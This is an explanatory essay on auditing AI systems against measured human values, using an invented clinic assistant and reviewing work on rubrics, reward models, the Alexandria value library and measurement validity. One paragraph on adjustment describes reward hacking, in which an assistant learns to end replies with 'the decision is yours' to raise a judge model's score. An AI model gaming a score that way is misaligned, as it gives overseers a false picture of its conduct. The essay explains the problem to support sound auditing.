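# Measured human values as a way to audit and correct AI

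## What it means to audit an AI by measured values

A value audit is a planned examination of an AI system's behaviour against stated values, with a reported result. A value is something people consider worth pursuing or respecting, such as honesty or fairness, and use to judge conduct. Auditors cannot observe honesty directly, so they need a value measure, which is a defined procedure that turns evidence about behaviour into a score for one value. The measure is a proxy, so its scores can fail to reflect the value itself. A library is a set of measures that an auditor can apply to the same system, singly or together. The larger aim is for such a library to be an interface through which people could see how an AI system behaves, understand its decisions and change it.

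In an invented example, a clinic gives its patients an assistant, built on a language model, that answers health questions. An auditor scores every answer from 0 to 1 on candour, safety and respect for the user's own choice. One patient writes that she has taken a prescription sleeping pill for two years and wants to stop this week. The assistant warns her that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal, including seizures in severe cases. It says it does not know which drug she takes and tells her to keep taking the pills until her doctor decides otherwise. The auditor gives this answer 0.75 for candour, 1.0 for safety and 0.25 for respect.

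### Values, preferences, goals and rules

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They propose an ordering in which values are the most general and abstract. People form goals when they apply their values to a particular situation, and their preferences rank the available options in light of both. In the clinic, the patient's goal is to stop taking the pills, and she would prefer to stop this week rather than next month. The value behind that goal might be independence, or a clear head in the morning, but her message doesn't show which. McKinlay and colleagues warn that someone who audits a goal will not necessarily see the values that led to it.

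A rule such as "Never advise a change of dose" is different again, because it specifies what to do but not why. The assistant's reply followed that rule exactly and still did badly on respect.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes a definition of values that a grader could work with from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On his account, values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and intimate, but only the second criterion expresses something she cherishes. The paper then compares what different kinds of guidance would offer a grader when a Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion. A preference would be for some abortion policy, and a rule might be to follow the word of the religious leader.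 "Tradition" is a value in the broad sense, but it gives the grader almost nothing to look for. A value in Taylor's sense gives the grader a question to ask about the chatbot's answer: does it help her find people with more wisdom and life experience? The same exercise splits "honesty" into several values, including matching one's claims to the evidence and taking care that the listener does not misread them. An auditor who scores honesty has therefore already chosen which of these values to measure.

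People find it easier to pick between two options than to state what they care about, which gives preferences a practical advantage. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this advantage doesn't make up for the drawbacks. A record of choices mixes values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, so a person who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether ambition or pressure drives her. If choices were taken as proof of what people value, two years of renewed prescriptions would count as evidence that the clinic's patient likes her pills. A ranking also leaves out reasons, such as that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible.

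Edelman and colleagues criticize values written as plain text almost as strongly. Their examples include the model specification, a developer's account of how its model should behave, which some developers call a constitution. They object that free text doesn't specify what a value is or how values fit together. They would replace both approaches with structured representations that keep reasons and social setting attached, though they concede that this alternative is still mostly theoretical. Their criticism is better supported than their alternative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an earlier critique, makes the less ambitious proposal of aligning a system with the standards that suit its social role, as negotiated by the people with a stake in it. That would justify scoring a health assistant on candour even when a patient would prefer to hear something soothing.

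### From an abstract value to a score

Operationalising a value means specifying how observations will be used to measure it. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level account of this process from the political scientists Adcock and Collier and apply it to text that demeans social groups.

The first level is the background concept, which covers everything anyone might mean by demeaning text. The researchers narrow this to a systematised concept, the second level, by choosing particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They define one count for each pattern and decide to add the counts together. The third level is the instrument. Building it involves choosing the annotators (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or cheaper crowdworkers),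 writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running pilots. Applying the instrument to a sample of outputs produces the measurements, which are the fourth level.

Keeping the levels apart matters because mistakes at different levels need different repairs. If the patterns leave out common slurs, for example, training annotators better would not help, because the gap is in the concept. Patients and nurses can join an argument about the concept without knowing anything about software, which matters if the measures are supposed to be theirs.

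The clinic's third value shows the same descent. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) breaks human agency into respect for autonomy, citizens' power to decide, and the chance to opt out of an automated decision, and then lists signs by which an assessor could recognise each. For single answers the auditor needs something finer: a criterion, meaning one checkable statement that counts towards a value measure. A weighted list of criteria for grading a response is a rubric. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, then

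score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Say the candour rubric has three criteria: the assistant should name the main risk (weight 2), give some idea how likely it is (weight 1), and admit what it cannot know about the case (weight 1). The reply about sleeping pills meets the first and third, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75. The respect rubric has four criteria of equal weight: the assistant should acknowledge what the user wants, offer a way to pursue it, set out more than one option, and leave the decision with her. The reply meets only the first. It never mentions that patients can often come off such drugs by reducing the dose gradually under supervision, which is roughly what she was asking for.

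Translating a value into measurable quantities always discards part of its meaning. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza describe how stakeholders designing a city traffic system first agree on labels such as "safety" and then tie each label to observable quantities, in this case accidents and traffic violations. A city in permanent gridlock would score fairly well on both because its traffic would barely move. Noriega and Plaza also point out that people can agree on the word "safety" while meaning different things by it, so they may disagree once someone proposes specific measures.

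A measure is valid to the degree that it captures what it is named after, and reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when another rater repeats it or when the wording or occasion changes. A measure can be reliable but invalid, like the accident count in the gridlocked city. Validity also depends on the setting. Wallach and colleagues hold that users must re-examine it whenever they use an instrument in a new context. A candour rubric that works for questions about medication may be useless, or cruel, for questions from someone whose father is dying.

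### How scores train a model

Scores can also shape the system they describe. A developer first trains a language model to predict how a piece of text continues, which does not by itself make the model helpful or safe. In a later stage, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore be preferred about 73% of the time. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers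 more likely.

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's responses, typically by following written instructions such as a rubric. It can score thousands of answers for the auditor, and it can also replace the human raters in training.

The reward in this scheme is a single number. Klingefjord and colleagues call the method very difficult to audit because nobody can trace how a particular comparison influenced a particular output. A library of value measures would split the reward into named parts. Anyone who recombined the parts would have to give each a value weight, which sets how much that measure counts, but at least the weights would be visible.

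### What alignment research has measured so far

Few researchers have explicitly explained how they get from a value to a measure of it. This finding comes from a review by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They began with four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers that cite them, sorted these by citations and kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two co-authors annotated each paper using a rubric of 13 questions. The team added the question of whether a paper defines or describes value at all after a first pass found few papers that did.

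By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 90% treated values as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 9% worked from principles. Most (91%) did not identify any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

The first of those figures is less reliable than it looks. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, but a version that adjusts for this is 0.50, which is still only moderate. Agreement was higher on the preference question, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, though the fifteen rows of their reliability statistics average about 70%.

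Three of the four papers used to build the sample have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences. The study appeared in August 2026, but the papers in it date from 2016 to 2024. It therefore supports a claim about the mainstream of feedback-based alignment up to 2024, but not about the two years since.

McKinlay and colleagues found a different gap. They divide alignment work into identifying and operationalising values, and calibration, which means detecting and repairing misalignment as people and circumstances change. Researchers had neglected calibration, the part that matters most to anyone who hopes to run an AI system through its value scores. Most of the evaluations in the review relied on simulations or theoretical proofs, and only two studies had people explore or interact with a system to assess its alignment.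 The review's search ended in November 2023, and a single coder coded the papers, 85 of the 172 in full.

### Three uses of a library

An auditor may want a library for inspecting a system, for interpreting a decision or for adjusting what the system does.

Inspecting means learning how the system behaves over many cases. The clinic might find from a thousand answers that respect averages 0.4 and is lowest on questions about medication. Inspection can also cover the training data. *Value Imprint* (2024), for example, applies a taxonomy of human values to datasets of human feedback.

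Interpreting means explaining why the system made a decision, such as why the assistant told the patient to keep taking her pills. A respect score of 0.25 describes the answer, but it does not show that the model considered her wishes and ranked safety above them. The model may have reproduced a stock phrase from its training text. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, and a score that a judge model computes from the finished answer is not guaranteed to do that.

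Adjusting means changing the behaviour. Suppose the clinic has the developer train the assistant on the respect score, and the average rises to 0.9. The assistant may now explain how to taper off a drug, or it may have learned to end every answer with "the decision is yours", a phrase the judge model scores highly. The second outcome is reward hacking, which means raising the score that training rewards in a way that fails to achieve, or undermines, what the score stands for.

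Success at inspection, interpretation or adjustment does not guarantee success at the others, because each requires a different link between the score and the system. Inspection requires only that the score correlate with the value in the answers the auditor sampled. Interpretation requires the score to correspond to a cause inside the model. Adjustment by training requires the link to hold for the new behaviour that training produces. Similarly, a thermometer can show that a patient has a fever without showing which infection caused it, and cooling the thermometer does not treat the patient. Adjustment can also succeed without interpretation. A developer may add one line to the assistant's instructions and see real improvement in its answers without knowing why the line worked.

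### Five conditions for a working interface

For a library to do all three jobs, five things have to be true of it.

1. Coverage: the library has a measure for each value that matters in the setting. The clinic's has none for privacy, so an assistant that forwarded patients' messages to an insurer could still score 1.0 on everything.
2. Validity: each measure captures the value whose name it carries.
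3. Connection: the scores correspond to something that drives the behaviour, so that a person who acts on them has hold of a cause.
4. Comprehensibility: the people who rely on the scores understand them. A nurse who reads 0.25 as "a quarter of patients felt disrespected" has misread it, and the fault may lie with the display.
5. Robustness: the measures keep their meaning after someone has optimised a model against them.

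Klingefjord and colleagues offer a precedent with six criteria for what a developer trains a model towards, which should be fine-grained, generalisable, scalable, robust, legitimate and auditable. These criteria only partly overlap with the five conditions. They use "robust" to mean that outsiders can't easily manipulate the choice of values, whereas the fifth condition concerns the danger of training the model on the scores. They use "legitimate" to mean that the people affected endorse the values. The five conditions address legitimacy only through coverage, since somebody has to decide what matters in the setting.

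Inspection can work with only coverage, validity and comprehensibility. Interpretation requires connection, and adjustment by training requires robustness. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. The clinic's three measures fit on a phone screen but miss privacy. A library of three hundred might miss very little, but most of the patients it was meant to serve would struggle to understand it.

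## Building a library of value measures

To build a library, people gather candidate values, define each one, break it into criteria, choose how to score it, remove overlaps and record what they left out. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of these steps for social media in enough detail to show where each can go wrong. Its library holds 78 values, which people can use to reorder the posts they see on X. The clinic with the health assistant has only three measures and still needs one for privacy, so it first has to find out what else it has missed.

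### Where candidate values come from

Psychologists have already compiled lists of values that a library can draw on. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values includes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values tend to conflict. Power and achievement are neighbours, for example, because both involve social standing. Among the broader groups of values, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Someone building a library can use the circle to guess which measures will conflict. An AI system's scores may not follow the same pattern, though, since Schwartz worked from what people reported about themselves.

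*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) took 56 narrower values from Schwartz's work and asked people whether an AI assistant should align with each of them in a given situation, such as healthcare. The list is broad, but it omits privacy, and many of its entries describe a human life rather than an assistant's conduct. For example, "clean" means staying neat and tidy, and "enjoying life" covers food, sex and leisure.

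Lists of values made for one domain fit it better. Medical ethics commonly uses four: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes work with doctors at a Barcelona hospital to model these four values, so that an AI system can show the doctors how well a decision matches them. If the clinic started from this list, it would also notice that it has no measure for justice and that nobody is checking whether older patients get worse answers.

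*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, by Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, lists eleven values for AI systems in general. Yurrita and colleagues started from a review of published AI principles and arranged the values in a circle modelled on Schwartz's. Privacy, security and performance lie opposite transparency and explainability. Respect for the public interest, fairness and non-discrimination lie opposite contestability, human control and human agency. Privacy and explainability do conflict in their invented example, where a life insurer explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with similar people in its training data, which exposes those people's medical details. But Schwartz placed his values by how people's ratings correlated, whereas Yurrita and colleagues placed theirs by reading ethics documents, so an auditor should treat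 the oppositions as guesses to test against actual scores.

A builder can also extract values from real conversations. Ge and Gretzel produced one of Alexandria's sources this way, by coding 570 posts by tourism organisations on the Chinese platform Weibo, along with 3,137 responses. Their list includes "correcting information" and "asking for a better deal". The items are easy to detect because each started as something people had written, but some of them are acts rather than values. Extraction can also produce a very long list. Researchers at Anthropic found 3,307 values in Claude's conversations, far more than a patient could look through. Extraction also misses values that don't appear in the conversations. If the clinic's assistant never offers anyone a choice, a list drawn from its replies will probably not include choice.

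None of the three kinds of source would be enough for the clinic on its own. The medical list comes closest, because the clinic's staff are already accountable for its four values. Schwartz's inventory and the patients' own messages are useful mainly for finding what that list left out.

### From a value to criteria

The next step is definition, and builders disagree about how strict to be. Edelman and colleagues want a framework to specify what can count as a value, so that it excludes arbitrary goals. Kolluri and colleagues accept anything with a definition concrete enough for labelling. Their library therefore contains "Equality" but also "Spam, Reposts, Bots", and they concede that without a clearer boundary its entries may become no different from topic filters. The looser rule is tolerable when a user is sorting her own feed, but an auditor who reports that a system "respects human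 values" needs the stricter one, or must at least say which entries are values.

In *Design for values*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) divides defining a value into conceptualising it, which means clarifying what it is, and specifying it, which means turning it into norms and requirements for one setting. Privacy, for example, has at least three conceptions. It can mean secrecy, so that others do not know the information, or control, so that people decide what they share and with whom. It can also mean contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only where the norms of its context allow, as from patient to doctor but not from patient to employer.

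Van de Poel applies all three conceptions of privacy to a health app and gets a different design from each. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users set and revise their permissions. If it means contextual integrity, the app needs built-in limits on where data can go. Suppose the clinic's assistant forwards messages to an insurer, and patients agreed to this in a form they barely read. The assistant might pass a measure based on control but would fail one based on contextual integrity, so the clinic has to choose a conception before anyone writes criteria for the measure.

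To specify values, van de Poel uses a values hierarchy with three levels. Values are at the top. Below them are norms, which state what respecting a value means in a particular context, and below those are design requirements. Each lower item exists *for the sake of* the one above it. A team can work down from a value, or up from a requirement by asking what it is for.

IoF2020, a European project on digital farming, provides a worked example for autonomy. Its *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* gives two norms, to choose the option that supports users' autonomy and to refrain from steering their decisions. It suggests requirements such as always showing the available options and listing the pros and cons of each. The clinic can build "respect for the user's own choice" in the same way. The table adds a criterion on advantages and drawbacks to the clinic's existing four and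 applies all five to the reply about the sleeping pills.

| Norm | Criterion: the assistant… | Reply about the pills |
|---|---|---|
| Start from what the patient wants | acknowledges what she wants | met |
| Start from what the patient wants | offers a way to pursue it | not met |
| Equip her to choose | sets out more than one option | not met |
| Equip her to choose | gives the main advantages and drawbacks of each option | not met |
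| Do not steer her | leaves the decision with her | not met |

With equal weights, the same reply now scores 1/5, or 0.20, instead of 0.25. Anyone comparing this month's average with last month's therefore has to know which version of the rubric produced each.

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) stresses that each step down the hierarchy is supported by reasons that stakeholders give in their own context, not by deduction. A patient who writes that he has crushing chest pain needs one instruction, to call an ambulance, and a reply that laid out three options with their drawbacks would be dangerous. The respect measure therefore needs a condition for when it applies, such as that more than one medically reasonable course of action exists.

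*Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) usefully requires norms to be comprehensive enough that fulfilling them counts as adhering to the value. The clinic can test its norms by trying to write a reply that meets all five criteria but would still offend the patient. A reply that opened with a lecture on dependency would probably do both, which suggests that a norm about tone is missing. The paper also defines requirements only in terms of a system's inputs and outputs, so an auditor can check them without access to the model's workings.

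### A formal version of the hierarchy

A computer needs a more exact structure to store and combine value measures. Osman and d'Inverno define a value taxonomy as a triple, V = (N, E, I).

- *N* is a set of nodes. Some are labels for abstract concepts, such as "fairness". Others are properties, meaning conditions that a computer can check automatically.
- *E* is a set of arrows, each pointing from a more general node to a more specific one. The arrows never form a loop, which makes the structure a directed acyclic graph.
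- *I* is a function that gives a node its importance, or leaves it undefined.

Properties can appear only at the ends of paths, where nothing more specific follows. A node may have several parents. For example, "equal treatment" belongs under both "equality" and "social justice", which is why the structure is a graph rather than a tree.

The running example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, defined by the property that nobody asks for help more often than she offers it. A later community supported older people, who mostly asked for help and rarely volunteered. Its members understood fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. The taxonomy keeps both meanings under one label, so a community can see the one it rejected as well as the one it uses.

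Importance has to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be an aggregate of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno ask three things of the aggregation. The order of the children should not matter, children of equal importance should give their parent that same importance, and raising a child's importance should never lower the parent's. Together these conditions make the aggregate a kind of average, which always lies between the least and the most important child. In the simplest version, for a node *n* with children *c*₁ to *c*ₖ,

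I(*n*) = (I(*c*₁) + I(*c*₂) + … + I(*c*ₖ)) / *k*

on a scale from −1, for full opposition, to 1. Suppose patients rate the clinic's three norms at 0.9 for starting from what the patient wants, 0.6 for equipping her to choose and 0.3 for not steering her. Respect then has an importance of 0.6. If someone adds the norm about tone and patients rate it 0.2, respect falls to 0.5, although nobody has come to care less about it. Under this rule a value's importance depends partly on how finely the builders divide it, so they should be wary of using it directly as a value weight.

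The other difficulty is measuring the items at the bottom of the graph. The uHelp software can count requests and offers, but no counter exists for "leaves the decision with her", so a person or a judge model has to decide whether a reply meets it. Both make mistakes, and the formal definition has no place to record how often.

### Direct and proxy measures

In decision analysis, the study of how to structure hard choices, an attribute is a scale that shows how far an option achieves an objective. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) say attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, and they distinguish natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is a scale already in general use that describes the consequence itself, such as the number of patients who have a seizure. Where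 no such scale exists, analysts construct one, as the clinic did with its rubric for respect. A proxy attribute describes something linked to the consequence, such as whether the reply mentioned seizures.

Whether an attribute is direct depends on the objective. If the clinic wants replies that name the main risk, checking whether a reply names it is direct. If the clinic wants patients to understand the risk, the same check is a proxy, because a patient may skim or misread the sentence. In the broad sense every value measure is a proxy, but some are many more steps away from what people care about than others.

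Decision analysts advise starting from objectives and breaking them down into parts that can be quantified. In practice, the measurements often exist before anyone has set objectives. The clinic's software, for example, may already log the length of each reply and how often the assistant refers patients to a doctor. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* addresses this situation. The decision maker receives a list of attributes, identifies her objectives and then models how the attributes predict them. The clinic would need to consider, for instance, that a high referral rate could mean the assistant is cautious or that it avoids every hard question.

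### Five ways to score

The easiest method is to give the model a questionnaire, which people can also fill in for comparison. Shen and colleagues had 112 people and five language models rate the 56 values from −2 to 2, averaging each model's answers over eight wordings of each question. They reduced every rating to agreement or disagreement and measured the match between people and models with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.529. The human sample was thin, with only four people for each combination of four situations and seven countries. A more basic limit is that a questionnaire records what a model endorses, which may differ from how it acts. The clinic's assistant could agree strongly with "choosing own goals" and still write the same reply about the pills.

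A rubric scores conduct against visible criteria, so a patient who thinks the clinic has misunderstood respect can point to the line she objects to. But a reply gets no credit for doing something good that nobody thought to list, and someone has to read each reply and apply the criteria.

Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples to recognise a particular value in text. Such a model can be small and need little compute to run, and it stays the same until someone retrains it. Each new value usually requires a new set of labels. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reduces this need with Value Kaleidoscope, a model trained to judge whether a value bears on a situation and what it implies there. The model takes the value as a written description, so a user can try one that has no labelled set of its own. Sorensen found that the model's judgments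 changed when details of the situation changed. A measure of respect would need this sensitivity to distinguish the sleeping pills case from the chest pain case.

A judge model needs no training for the task. The builder can change the measure by editing a sentence of the judge's instructions, which makes a library of 78 values practical. But the judge may grade one value well and another poorly. The measure may also shift when the company that runs the model updates it, even if the definition stays the same.

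The most direct evidence is the outcome, such as whether the patient came off the pills and whether she had a seizure. Only outcomes can reveal effects that nobody designed for. Van de Poel gives the example of energy-efficient products that people use more because they are cheaper to run, which cancels the energy saving. Similarly, an assistant that explains tapering very well might lead patients to try it without a doctor. But outcomes take months to arrive, serious ones are rare, and they depend on much besides the assistant's reply, so we can't use them to grade a thousand answers within a week.

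These methods work in combination. A rubric lists what to look for, and a judge model or a nurse applies it. The clinic could reasonably have a judge model score every reply against a rubric, have nurses regrade some of them, and follow up with a small sample of patients to see whether high-scoring replies went with better outcomes.

### Alexandria, from 145 values to 78

Kolluri and colleagues wanted to give users of X an alternative to ranking by likes, reposts and other engagement. They took 145 values from six existing systems. Three of the systems came from general social science: Rokeach's value survey, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The others were Ge and Gretzel's Weibo list, a set of values for recommender systems that about 40 experts rated and refined, and a taxonomy built from what 212 Reddit users wrote about their communities.

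Two members of the team then went through the list separately and resolved their disagreements afterwards. They kept a value only if it concerned the content of a post, if a reader could identify it from that one post, and if the judgment did not depend heavily on personal taste. This left 111 values. They kept the original definitions as far as they could and cut references to particular platforms. For example, the definition of "caring for others" was originally about replies to tourism organisations, and they changed it to "users express their concerns for others such as their health and happiness".

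The definitions went into the instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which rated each post 0, 1 or 2 for the absence, weak presence or strong presence of a value. To rank a feed, the software multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results:

score of a post = *r*₁*w*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂ + …

The user gives positive weights to values she wants more of and negative weights to those she wants less of. If she sets "Wisdom" to 1 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" to −0.5, a post rated 2 on the first and 1 on the second scores 1.5.

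To remove overlapping values, the team collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds, had the model label them for all 111 values, and drew a sample of 100 posts for each value. They then merged any two values with a correlation of 0.6 or above, keeping whichever came first. For example, they merged "Happiness" into "Cheerful". This left 78 of the 111 values.

Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a judgment call. At a correlation of 0.6, one label accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other (0.6 squared), so some merged pairs may have differed in ways that mattered to somebody. The result can also depend on the order of the list. Suppose value B correlates at 0.65 with both A and C, but A and C correlate at only 0.4 with each other. If A comes first, it absorbs B, leaving A and C. If B comes first, it absorbs both A and C, leaving only B.

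Two values can be correlated without meaning the same thing. The clinic's replies probably pair warnings about risk with advice to see a doctor nearly every time, but a patient who gets only the advice doesn't learn about the danger. Yurrita and colleagues instead keep overlaps between values visible. Their framework counts data protection under privacy and again under security, as resilience to attacks. This helps an assessor understand how values are related, but adding the scores together counts the same safeguard twice. A library could keep such values as separate entries and count the shared criterion only once in any total.

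### How accurate the labels were

Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 of the values against human judgment, two from each source. For each value, they had five people rate each of about 30 posts. In 81.2% of cases, the model agreed with the rounded average of the five ratings on whether the value was present. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for "Restraint" to 100% for "Biological and physiological needs". Needs such as food and sleep are easy to spot, but restraint, which Hofstede meant as a feature of whole societies, is hard to find in a single post. Abstractness can't fully explain the differences, though, because the model reached 88.2% on "Transcendence needs", defined as helping others achieve self-actualisation.

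The model made different kinds of errors for different values. For "Knowledgeable People", it caught every post in which the raters saw the value, but the raters did not see it in 29% of the posts the model flagged. For "National security", it had no false positives but missed 18% of the posts in which the raters saw the value. An auditor would want to know which kind of error a measure makes, since false positives inflate a system's score and missed cases lower it.

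On the three-point scale, the model's ratings were off by 0.45 on average, while a single person's ratings were off by 0.61 from the average of the other four people's. The model was closer on 10 of the 12 values. This comparison may slightly favor the model, because its target was a rounded average, which a whole-number rating can match exactly, and Kolluri and colleagues don't mention rounding the target for people.

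Two further limits matter more. The posts were split evenly among those the model had labelled 0, 1 and 2, so two-thirds had a positive label, and accuracy on an ordinary feed could be quite different. The other 66 values also have no accuracy figures of their own. A newer judge model might do better than GPT-4o-mini, but someone would still have to check its accuracy on each value.

### How people used the library

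The team interviewed 12 people who tried Alexandria on their own feeds, first with one of the six systems and then with the full library. Ten preferred the full library. Some said it let them be more precise, and others said they found wordings that made more sense to them. Everyone used the full library second, after some practice, so the order could explain part of the preference.

A larger experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 257 people to use either the full library (44 people) or one of the six systems (the rest) for ten minutes. In the full library, 31.8% of participants chose even the least popular value, "Committing", and 48 values were each chosen by fewer than half. Kolluri and colleagues take this as evidence that people differ enough to need a large library.

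Eighteen values differed in average weight between the two conditions, and 17 of these got less weight from people who had the full library. "Equality" fell from 0.50 to 0.07, possibly because people moved to more specific values such as "Broadminded" or "Tolerance". People may also have had less attention for each value because they spread it over 78 items. Those with the full library set about 38 values on average in a short session, which doesn't suggest long reflection. The five values that the software showed them first were all among the eight most used.

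The better evidence for a larger library comes from the values that participants looked for and did not find. In the groups with a single system, 84 answers named such a value. Two coders agreed that the full library contained a counterpart for 55 of them, though their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49). Combining six lists therefore closed about two-thirds of the gaps that users noticed. The remaining requests included wealth, queerness and cultural values, so some of them concerned people's identities.

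The experiment shows that people will use a large library and can find more of what they want in it. The experiment was too short to show whether they would keep using it, or whether their feeds became better for them. As a separate check, the team gave three language models pairs of feeds and asked which feed in each pair followed the user's chosen values. The models picked correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

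### Values that a single item cannot show

Alexandria's first filter removed some of the values that critics of social media care about most. "Diversity of Content" is a property of a feed and "Control over your recommender" is a property of the platform, so neither can be judged from a single post. The Reddit list shrank the most, from 29 values to 9, because it came from asking people about communities, and a single post doesn't show a community's size or how it is run. Kolluri and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of posts show none of the 78 values. That is good coverage of posts, but it isn't evidence about the values the filter had already removed.

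Any library that scores one item at a time will miss problems that appear only when items are compared. The clinic's three measures all grade single replies, so the assistant could do well on each while giving women vaguer answers than men. A builder can guard against this by asking, for every candidate measure, whether the value is a property of a single reply or of a set of replies.

| The value is a property of | Example in the clinic | Evidence the measure needs |
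|---|---|---|
| one reply | candour | the reply |
| many replies | equal treatment | replies to messages that differ only in who the patient is |
| a relationship over time | not fostering dependence on the assistant | one patient's messages over several months |
| the organisation around the model | privacy | records of where the data went, and the clinic's policies |

Yurrita and colleagues develop the last row most fully. They accept three kinds of evidence that a system meets a criterion: measurable quantities, practices that developers follow, and documents that tell people what they can do with the system. Their framework has six criteria for privacy, covering consent, data protection, and people's ability to restrict, correct, erase and see their data. The evidence for these includes a written declaration of consent, a statement of how long the organisation keeps the data, and a complaints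 form, none of which would appear in a reply about sleeping pills.

A library can hold all four kinds of value if each entry specifies the evidence its measure uses. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) makes a related case for hierarchies of norms, which it says suit assessment questions, automatic tests and continual monitoring equally well. The drawback is that the scores then arrive at different times and in different forms. The clinic could have a candour score within seconds of each reply, an equal-treatment score every month, and a privacy assessment once a year.

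### Recording what was left out

Users of a finished library can't tell which values were left out unless someone recorded them. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* reports on a session about how to put a set of values for digital projects into practice. Inviting every interest group to take part is a lot of work, but a smaller group can put the values into practice if it records its steps well enough to account for them later. One participant suggested an online document that more people could contribute to over time.

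Even careful teams make mistakes. *Alexandria* counts 145 source values in its main text, but its table of what happened to them adds up to 146. The table also gives "Accuracy (factuality)" as an example of a value dropped because it requires outside fact-checking, but that value is in the final 78 and participants used it. This second error matters to anyone who turns up the accuracy setting, because GPT-4o-mini was given only the post and had nothing to check it against.

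A record also has to allow for change. According to Van de Poel, a new value can emerge, an old one can become relevant to a technology, and a value's importance, best conception or specification can shift. The clinic's file on respect would therefore include the conception the clinic chose, the five criteria and their weights, the condition that excludes emergencies, and the date the fifth criterion was added. The file's list of omissions would start with privacy and justice and name the person who decided to launch without them.

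## Checking that a measure captures its value

The clinic's rubric scores a reply about sleeping pills for respect, but the clinic has no evidence yet that the score tracks respect. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social science methods for gathering such evidence into machine learning. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to test the assumptions that link a proxy to its construct, the thing it stands for. For example, many US models that choose patients for extra care predict each patient's costs, on the assumption that cost reflects need. But Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

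Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so an auditor has to build a case for a measure from several tests. Reliability comes first, because a score that changes at random can't closely track respect or any other value.

### Reliability

Test-retest reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same over time when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The clinic can test its judge model's reliability by having it grade the same stored replies in two different weeks. Stored replies are needed because the assistant may change between the two weeks, and a different score for new replies could then be correct.

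Jacobs and Wallach leave out inter-rater reliability (agreement between raters) because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. The clinic needs it because someone has to decide whether each reply meets each criterion. Suppose two nurses grade 100 replies, marking only yes or no for whether each one respects the user's choice.

| | Nurse B: yes | Nurse B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: yes | 50 | 10 |
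| Nurse A: no | 10 | 30 |

The nurses agree on 80 replies, so their raw agreement is 0.80. They would have agreed on some of these even if they had graded without reading. Each nurse says yes to 60% of the replies, so by chance both would say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time and both would say no 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time, which makes 0.52 in total. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters achieved:

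κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

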